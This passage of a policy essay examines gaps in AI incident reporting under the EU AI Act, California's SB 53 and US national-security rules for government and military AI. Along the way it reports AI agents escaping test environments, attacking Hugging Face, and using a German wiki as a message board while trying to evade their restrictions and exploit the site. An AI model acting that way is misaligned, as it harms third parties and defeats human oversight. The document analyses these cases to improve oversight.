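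This objection has some force against the present law, which requires so little information, but much less against a better law that required more. Hugging Face noticed the break-in, understood that an AI agent was responsible and was willing to say so. Many victims would not do all three. A small company may never detect a careful intruder, and a bank may prefer not to tell its customers. OpenAI identified its own agents only four days after Hugging Face's announcement. It is impossible to know what OpenAI would have found or published if Hugging Face had stayed silent.

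Anthropic's announcement is better evidence for voluntary disclosure, because the company reported on itself. But it came soon after OpenAI's, when journalists and legislators were asking whether other developers had similar problems, and a company may disclose less without that pressure. OpenAI was also sued after publishing its account. The lawsuit may be justified, but other companies will consider it when deciding whether to disclose. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting brings more scrutiny to companies that offer information than to those that don't. A legal duty reduces this disadvantage, because companies that stayed silent would be breaking the law.

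Employees are the other possible source, but the wording in SB 53 that excuses a company from reporting an event also makes it riskier for its employees to report it. The law protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation, for example a failure to report a critical safety incident. But if the event doesn't meet the definition, the company hasn't broken that rule. Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected if they report a serious danger to the public, but only one that results from a catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from coming forward.

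The overseer could estimate how many intrusions nobody has disclosed by comparing two sources. Suppose that victims disclose 12 attacks by AI agents in a year, developers disclose 30, and six attacks appear in both groups. Developers have then disclosed half of the attacks that victims know about. If they disclose half of all attacks, the total is

$$\frac{12 \times 30}{6} = 60.$$

The two groups together disclosed 36 different attacks, so 24 would remain unknown. This method works only if a victim's disclosure doesn't affect whether the developer discloses the same attack. But a developer is more likely to disclose an attack after the victim has, as OpenAI did, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out stolen weights and deception inside a company, because these usually have no outside victim to disclose them.

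## Testing the EU AI Act

The three American state laws mostly concern very large dangers and barely address AI in hiring. The European Union's AI Act covers hiring and can require a report after a single death.

The Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for uses and for models. A high-risk AI system is one used in a listed product or area, such as hiring or policing. Its provider is the company that puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must register the system if its use is on the Act's main list, and must report serious incidents, mostly to national authorities. The Act classifies the most capable general models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, whatever people use them for. Their providers report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act does not cover systems for purely military use.

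### Eight areas of life

Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Annex I lists EU product laws, for example on medical devices and lifts. AI in such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety check. Annex III, the main list of uses, covers eight areas:

- biometrics, such as facial recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
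- employment
- essential services, such as public benefits, credit, and life and health insurance
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Each area has its own list of specific uses, and only those are high-risk. For example, the list includes systems that price health insurance but not systems that price car insurance.

Providers must register Annex III systems in an EU database, which the public can search except for a restricted section on police and border systems. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must register too, but private companies that use one don't have to. Anyone will be able to look up a program that screens job applicants and read what it is for, but the database won't show which private employers use it.

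### Providers that exempt themselves

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though the system's use is in Annex III. The system must not pose a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past human decisions, and doesn't replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
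- It does preparatory work for a later assessment.

A program that converts job applications to a standard format could qualify for the exemption, but one that scores applicants on their personal data could not, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The provider makes this decision alone, but it must write down its assessment before launch, show it to a national authority on request, and enter the system in the EU database.

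In November 2025 the Commission proposed to stop registering these exempted systems. The European Parliament and the member states kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted on 8 July 2026, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but it deletes two points from the form for exempted systems. These are point 7, a short summary of the provider's reasons for the exemption, and point 9, the list of member states where the system was available.

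The entry still gives the provider, the system's name and purpose, and the condition the provider relies on. A reader might learn that a company thinks its recruitment program performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. A national authority can ask for the full assessment, but it first has to pick out the entry, which no longer shows whether the system is on sale in that authority's country. The change saves providers very little work, because they still have to write the assessment and could have copied a few sentences from it into the entry.

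Authorities can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules, so the penalty targets evasion more than honest mistakes. But if a provider decides that its system isn't in Annex III, it registers nothing, and authorities have no entry to check.

The amendment also changes how providers classify AI in the products covered by Annex I. Systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance no longer count as safety components unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Without that exception, the rule could miss a case like that of General Motors, whose staff treated a deadly ignition switch as a matter of customer convenience. The exception would cover an AI version of the switch, provided the engineers understood what happened when it failed.

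### Later start dates

The amendment postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The delay covers the article that classifies systems as high-risk, so in practice registration and incident reports for Annex III systems probably won't begin before December 2027 either.

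The rules will apply to systems already on the market by then only after a significant change in design. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could sell copies of it for years without registering it. This gives the company a reason to launch early and put off improvements. Providers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Who can change the list

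The Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation by adopting a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects within three months. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the use must belong to one of Annex III's eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as the uses already listed. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it wouldn't weaken protection under EU law.

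Adding a ninth high-risk area would require legislation. The Commission must review the listed uses every year, but it doesn't have to review the areas until August 2028.

Its first yearly review came out on 20 May 2026. Staff consulted the member states and held a public consultation in the summer of 2025, which drew 547 responses. They also sorted 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in an OECD database compiled mostly from news reports.

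Almost half of these incidents were outside the Act's scope or already covered by other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. About 10% concerned Annex I products, mainly medical devices and self-driving cars. The Commission looked more closely at about 30%, and a third of those, roughly 380, fell in the Annex III areas. Many involved uses already on the list, but a considerable number did not clearly match any listed use, with political disinformation the main example.

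The Commission proposed no change to Annex III, mainly because the high-risk rules did not apply yet and its classification guidelines were unfinished. Most of the member states that commented also thought a change would be premature. The Commission chose to keep monitoring several uses, including companion and mental health chatbots, debt collection, tenant screening, and decisions on gun licences.

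Waiting makes sense for uses that the existing list may turn out to cover, but less sense for mental health chatbots, because the Commission found that most of them fit none of the listed uses. When the high-risk rules start, providers of those chatbots will still have nothing to report. Companion chatbots don't obviously belong to any of the Act's eight high-risk areas, so the Commission may be unable to list them without new legislation.

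The review has two other weaknesses. The European Commission counted respondents who skipped the question about Annex III as satisfied with the list. Around 20% of all respondents suggested additions, so the share among those who answered must have been higher. The review's incident data also ended a year before publication. Still, the Commission studied incidents that nobody had a duty to report, which is a good way to find missing categories.

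Legislators acted faster on the Act's separate list of banned practices, which only they can change. The review found that the list did not cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual sexual images of real people. The July amendment banned both from 2 December 2026. It helped that an amending bill was already under negotiation. As with the UN arms register, an occasion to reopen the list mattered more than an easy procedure for changing it.

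### Models above 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a general model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has comparable capabilities, and can change the threshold by delegated act.

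Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from cyberattack, and report serious incidents. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that these duties still apply to models released under an open licence.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, while Meta declined in 2025. The Code's safety chapter specifies four risks that every signatory to it must assess:

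- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

California's definition of catastrophic risk contains versions of the first three but doesn't mention manipulation. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion in its safety framework, but as a signatory it has to assess harmful manipulation for the EU.

### A duty to look for other risks

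Signatories must also look for systemic risks that the Code doesn't specify. They have to consider dangers to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, then describe the search and its results in a report to the AI Office. The American state laws contain no such duty. A developer that took the Code's duty seriously would have to ask, for example, whether its chatbot damages users' mental health.

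This duty makes developers consider more dangers, but the overseer still won't hear about most of the risks that the reporting rules miss. The developer judges which risks are systemic. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and able to spread widely through the products built on them. A biased hiring program doesn't need an especially capable model, so a developer could reasonably leave it out.

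The search for risks also concerns what a model might do, and customers may later use the model in ways nobody considered. A developer could conclude before release that emotional dependence is a minor risk. If a customer then builds a companion app for teenagers, the AI Office may not hear about it. A catch-all duty like the one Britain's financial regulator imposes would also cover what happens after a product's launch.

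The AI Office can also request information from companies. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Some went to model developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, while others went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. A misleading answer can lead to a fine. This power is useful when a developer has overlooked a risk, but only if the AI Office already suspects there is something to ask about.

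### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55 requires a provider to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found such mandates for general-purpose AI only in the EU and China. California's mandate followed in January 2026.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reproduces the definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

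- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list of harms is much wider than California's. If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself and he does, the developer of a covered model probably has to report it, because the death may be an indirect result of the system's behaviour. SB 53 wouldn't require a report. A large fraud can count even if it causes less than a billion dollars in losses, and a discriminatory hiring decision might count as an infringement of fundamental rights.

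But the words "leads to" exclude near misses. An agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage has caused none of the four harms. California's provision on deception at least covers some events in which nobody gets hurt.

"Serious" is also hard to apply. DLA Piper calls many of the definition's terms undefined or vague, and a developer can't tell from the Act whether a loss of €50,000 is serious harm to property. The Commission has drafted guidance, but the law firm Freshfields points out that the draft applies only to high-risk systems, not to Article 55. Model developers do have a reporting template. The Commission also makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to report.

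The Code is more specific. A signatory's deadline runs from the moment it learns that its model was involved:

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---:|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

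The second row covers cybersecurity breaches, which are not among the four harms in the Act. A developer that has signed the Code should report stolen weights within five days, whereas in California nobody has to report the theft until someone is hurt. A developer that hasn't signed could argue that the Act itself doesn't require such a report.

### Hugging Face under European law

OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the attack but might not require reports of future incidents. The Act's wording is unclear about which harms and models it covers.

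The attack appears to have done little measurable harm. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it would be hard to argue that the disruption was irreversible or that the company is critical infrastructure. If the agents reached personal data, the attack may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The Code is simpler to apply, because a successful cyberattack on another company looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July.

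It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duties in Article 55 begin when a model goes on the market. OpenAI said the unreleased model was mainly responsible for this attack. If only released models count, the duty to report might depend on how much the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, contributed.

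A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a broader reading. The Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but it will if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, which it says happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which supports the Commission's reading, but OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test anything on Hugging Face.

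The Commission's reading suits the Act's purpose, because a hack does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. But under this reading, the duty to report depends on where an escaped agent attacks. If the same agent attacked only a company in Australia, with no effect on the EU market, the developer might not have to report it, even though its safeguards had failed in the same way.

The Act may also miss developers' internal use of their models. According to its recitals, which guide interpretation, the duties for models don't apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that uses an unreleased model to automate its research could claim this exclusion. The AI Office could answer that the research is essential to the company's next product. California's law clearly covers internal use.

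These disputes may soon get an official answer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over their agents' attacks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

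### Escapes that do no measurable harm

Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The agents stored results, shared answers, and sometimes tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit weaknesses in the site.

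OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership learned of it. The company also filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report. The Next Web points out that nothing was stolen and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so no deadline clearly applied.

OpenAI did not file a formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems after a software repository for the Ruby programming language. The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI reported one incident and not the other, and an outsider can't tell from the Act whether either decision was right. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies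 still decide how, when and what to report after AI systems break out.

The Commission would need new legislation to change the Act's definition. The Code's signatories could accept a new category sooner, as they already have for cybersecurity breaches. The trigger suggested for California, unauthorised use of an outside computer system, would also cover the wiki incident, whether or not anyone could show harm. It wouldn't help if a developer failed to notice the unauthorised use. In the wiki incident, outside researchers discovered the agents before anyone responsible for monitoring them did.

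### A debt-collection system

Suppose a Spanish energy company buys access to a general model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The company uses it to build a system that decides which customers with unpaid bills get a payment plan and which ones it takes to court. Debt collection isn't in Annex III, although the Commission is monitoring it. A fault leads the system to demand €400 each from 5,000 people who owe nothing. One of them, who was already ill, is hospitalised after weeks of threats.

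The energy company is the system's provider because it built the system and put it into service under its own name. Since the use isn't listed, the Act doesn't require the company to register the system, explain why it isn't high-risk, or report the fault. Data protection and consumer law still apply, but the authorities that enforce them may not know an AI system was involved.

Article 55 requires the model's developer to report serious incidents. The customer's illness could count as serious harm to health that the system indirectly caused. If all 5,000 people paid, they would lose €2 million, which might count as serious harm to property if the developer adds the losses together. But the developer may never find out, because the Act doesn't require the energy company to tell it, and the developer's own records might not show that the debts were false.

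The duties would be different if the company used the same model in recruitment, once the high-risk rules apply:

| | Debt collection, unlisted | Recruitment, exempt under Article 6(3) | Recruitment, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy company registers the system | No | Yes, with a shorter entry | Yes |
| Energy company records its assessment | No | Yes | Yes, with full technical documentation |
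| Energy company reports serious incidents | No | No | Yes, to the national authority |
| Model developer reports serious incidents | Yes, if it learns of them | Yes, if it learns of them | Yes, if it learns of them |

A harmless program that reformats job applications would therefore leave more of a record than the debt-collection system. The energy company also has some influence over which column applies. If its system estimates whether customers can afford to pay, that may count as assessing creditworthiness, which is a listed use. But the company could call the same estimate a "collection priority" and treat the system as unlisted.

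Under the 2026 amendment, if a customer turns a supplier's general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the supplier must give that customer technical documents, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance. If a developer builds the recruitment program itself, on its own model, it reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which passes the reports on to the national authority.

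Developers could fill much of the gap by contractually requiring every business customer to report serious incidents within a few days, whatever the customer uses the model for. The Code already encourages developers to make such reporting easy for customers and users. The requirement would be a small burden on customers if such incidents are rare, and developers could pass the reports on to the AI Office. Some customers would still not report incidents, but they would risk losing access to the model.

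## Testing the rules for government and military AI

If a Spanish army unit had used the same model to choose targets, the AI Act would not have applied to its system. The Act excludes any AI system that a company or government sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it applies to private contractors as well as armies. California's SB 53 bases its exclusion on the user instead, so however many people the federal government's lawful activity might kill, it can't count as a catastrophic risk.

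There are good reasons to leave armies out of a civilian AI law. The EU treaties make national security the responsibility of the member states, and the Act's recitals call international law a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. In the US, a state such as California would have little power to inspect the Air Force. But the exclusions leave governments to write the reporting rules for their own use of AI.

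### One model for civilians and soldiers

Developers now sell the same models to governments and militaries. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the US Defense Department chose OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to build prototype AI agents. The department has since certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems. The military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

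According to the AI Act's recitals, the Act covers products sold for both military and civilian purposes, as well as military systems that the police start using. The developer of a general model therefore keeps its duties under the Act even if it sells to armies. But the Act doesn't cover the army's own system, and the developer would probably not have to report an accident there. Under SB 53, the developer still has to publish its safety framework, but it doesn't have to assess what might happen if the military lawfully uses its model in a cyberattack. The government usually judges whether its own use is lawful, and a developer may not be able to see how its model is used on a classified network.

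Suppose a model sometimes merges the records of two people with similar names. A bank using it wrongly refuses someone a loan, and an air force using it puts the wrong man on a target list. The bank's customer can complain, and the developer may then find and fix the flaw. If the air force notices the flaw first, neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires it to tell the developer, so the bank may go on making the same mistake.

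A repair may also reach the air force late. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This stops a supplier from disabling a system in wartime, but it also adds a step to significant safety fixes. The military could at least send developers a description of each flaw without mentioning the mission, since an enemy would learn very little from knowing that a model confuses similar names.

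Some developers have tried to limit military use through their contracts. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon then took coercive action against the company. It is reasonable for an elected government, not its supplier, to decide how to fight. But a supplier that has agreed to any lawful use has much less reason to ask what its customer is doing than one that enforces limits.

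### What civilian agencies publish

American civilian agencies have the most open rules. Under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025, they must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The memorandum defines a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as housing, credit and government services. An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards.

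The agency decides which of its uses are high-impact, and the words "principal basis" leave it some discretion. It can argue that an official only consults a program's score before deciding on a claim, much as a European company can argue that its hiring program only does preparatory work. But the inventory also covers uses that aren't high-impact, so a mislabeled system should still have an entry, which a journalist or a rejected applicant can question. The EU's database has no entry for a system whose provider decides that it falls outside the high-risk list.

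Each agency's chief AI officer can waive the safeguards for a particular system if applying them would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must give written reasons, report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. This is a weak check because the officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, but outsiders at least learn about the waiver.

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory. The memorandum's safeguards also don't apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence, weapons and military command. Congress excluded routine software such as payroll from that category, but the Defense Department still doesn't have to list it publicly. Toh and Ayoub note that the military's AI inventories are secret, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more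 than 800 projects in 2023.

### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

The Pentagon has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review such a weapon before the department starts formal development and again before troops receive it. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, explains the version of January 2023, the first major update. (He led the group that drafted the original.)

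The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks the ones it finds would count. A missile that follows a tank an operator has chosen is only semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review. Some defences against incoming missiles are also exempt if a person supervises them.

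The directive does not cover cyber weapons, even fully autonomous ones. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed them. He may well be right, but overlapping rules did not prevent the explosion at West Fertilizer.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review in cases of "urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. The outlet said that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or the department had waived the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the updated directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons, although it accepted that the department was serious about having a policy.

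Software that recommends targets probably falls outside the 2023 directive. The military's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, phone locations and other data, and helps soldiers choose what to attack. It isn't a weapon in the usual sense, and a person is supposed to check its suggestions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, and acknowledges that this would require a new definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds it unclear how the current definitions would classify AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders.

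The definition depends on whether a person selects the target, not on how carefully they do it. Suppose a program recommends 200 targets during an eight-hour shift, and one officer accepts or rejects each. The officer has 2.4 minutes per target. With 20 recommendations, the officer would have 24 minutes. The directive treats both cases alike because a person selects the targets, but the officer has much less chance of noticing a mistake when reviewing 200. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators may become too willing to accept the software's suggestions.

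The Pentagon says that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, quotes an official who said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The report also covers a new targeting doctrine, approved in April, that describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The two statements are consistent because the official was describing current practice. But as the human role shrinks from approving each target to monitoring the system, targeting software may start to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon will decide when it does. The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon had not released it when the report was published.

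### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It isn't clear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met that deadline. The annual review is an improvement, because the first version went more than ten years without a major update. But if the update keeps the old definitions, the senior review still won't cover targeting software.

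The memorandum also replaced one that President Biden issued in 2024. Guidance under Biden's memorandum banned some uses of AI, such as removing human control from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It also required agencies to give the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of their high-impact national security uses, so someone outside each agency could read it even though it wasn't public.

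NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements that resemble the civilian rules where appropriate. It doesn't specify who will receive the reports, and a classified annex will deal with sensitive matters. The published text requires no report to Congress. For example, an agency can keep using a company that has repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies, but it must report the exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" but doesn't use the term in its published orders.

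The administration argues that earlier rules slowed the military down while competitors adopted AI with little regard for human oversight. It also points out that commanders remain accountable, and that any use must respect the Constitution and privacy law. The civil liberties group EPIC replies in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to these limits. A rule that commanders are accountable is better than none, but Congress can hold them to account only for uses it hears about.

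Members of Congress have had to ask for information about the directive themselves. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of rewriting it so quickly. His office said he wanted answers to six questions by 26 June, including how the new version would prevent AI-enabled systems from attacking American troops. A letter like this is a poor substitute for a regular report, because the senator has to know what to ask and Hegseth may not answer.

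### A threshold that outsiders can't read

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a review of powerful commercial models. The order, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the process in four steps:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
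2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order covers only one category of danger, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking would not qualify. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly does not require a licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the government covers too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

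The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still secret on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Politico report that it would exempt lower-cost AI software. Outsiders can read the lists in the other laws and criticise what they omit, but they have to rely on anonymous sources to learn that this framework has an exemption.

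The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers, but doesn't mention sharing them with Congress. The public may now get less information than before. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that days after Trump signed the order, his administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments.

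Companies that submit many models can gradually work out a secret threshold. Suppose the tests give a score from 0 to 100, and a developer learns both its models' scores and whether each model qualified. If each new model happened to score in the middle of the remaining range, every answer would halve that range. After six models, the developer would know the threshold to within

$$\frac{100}{2^6} \approx 1.6 \text{ points}.$$

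Real submissions would be less convenient, and the NSA's director might not rely on a single score. A large company would still learn much more than a newcomer. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

Critics also doubt that the review is voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after learning that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers, including Americans. Commerce partly lifted the controls on 26 June and removed them from Fable 5 on 30 June. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration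 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies now take part in the review because they fear the same treatment as Anthropic.

If that is right, the government probably sees more models than it would under a truly voluntary system. But nobody outside the government can check whether it treats companies equally. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give one political party early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and refuse the other. Secrecy would make such a case hard to detect. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have required review without relying on an existing statute or getting Congress to pass a new one.

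### Models that companies keep for themselves

The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to release a model to other partners, so a model that stays inside the company has no date to count from. *Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that broadly supports Trump's AI policy, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones.

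Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January, uses it internally, and releases it to partners on 1 May. The government could get access on 1 April at the earliest, after the company's staff had used the model for 90 days. It would find out late, as overseers did with Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. If the company never released the model, the government would not get even this late access. The institute notes that the government cannot see what Safe Superintelligence, a prominent AI company, is doing because the company has never released a model.

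A developer can ask the NSA about a model "under development", so the order may reach some internal models. But the institute finds it unclear whether the government would get to test the model at that stage. Under SB 53, California receives at least some information about catastrophic risks from such models through summaries of internal use.

The institute proposes three remedies. Officials could interpret the existing framework to include internal models, the president could require companies to give the government access, or companies could report regularly on their best internal models. A report might contain test scores and the computing power the models use. Regular reports look like the best start. Ten developers reporting monthly would send 120 reports a year, which a small office could read, and the reports would create fewer opportunities for theft than giving several agencies access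 to the models. Making the reports compulsory would probably require a statute.

Under all three options, the duty would begin when the government's tests show that a model matches or beats the company's best existing model. That would stop a company from avoiding disclosure by calling a model experimental. A small company's best model may be harmless, though, so the rule should also set a minimum level of capability.

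### How much has to stay secret

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents Executive Order 14409 as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. Keeping the NSA's hacking tests secret can help with these goals. If the agency published them, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and foreign governments would learn which abilities worry the agency most. Semafor's columnist adds that early access gives the government a head start in cyber attack and defence, which it would want to keep private in any case.

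These arguments justify hiding the tests but not the whole process. De Mooy observes that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She suggests setting a public threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review, and then testing models in secret. Some developers would stay just below a public threshold, and others would improve a model after training without crossing it. The government could reduce both problems by keeping the power to call in a model below the threshold for review, provided it gave its reasons in writing.

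Military secrecy has a stronger basis, because a detailed list of targeting systems would help an enemy. But a total for each broad category would reveal little, and cleared members of Congress can read the details. At present, access looks roughly like this:

| Use | Regulator or reviewer | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in a civilian agency | OMB receives the inventory | Can read the published inventory | Can read the published inventory |
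| Autonomous weapon | Senior Pentagon officials, unless they waive the review | A yearly report on weapons approved or deployed | The general policy, but few cases |
| Targeting software with human approval | The Pentagon, but probably not the senior review | Budgets, briefings and answers to questions | Some spending figures and news reports |
| Frontier model before release | The NSA and other agencies, if the developer takes part | No report required by the order | What the developer publishes |
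| Model for internal use only | Unclear in Washington; California gets risk summaries | No regular federal report | Very little |

None of the reviewers of military AI is independent of the executive branch. Congress is therefore the main outside check, and it often lacks even basic information about the systems the Pentagon is adopting, according to Toh and Ayoub.

### Reports that Congress could require

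Congress already requires a yearly report on autonomous weapons (see the table) under its defence law for fiscal year 2025. It could extend this requirement to software that recommends targets, whatever the Pentagon calls it. The report could state how many targets each system recommended, how long officers had to consider them, how many they rejected, and how many strikes turned out to be mistakes. As with the notices about troops in Niger, such facts would be more useful than a label.

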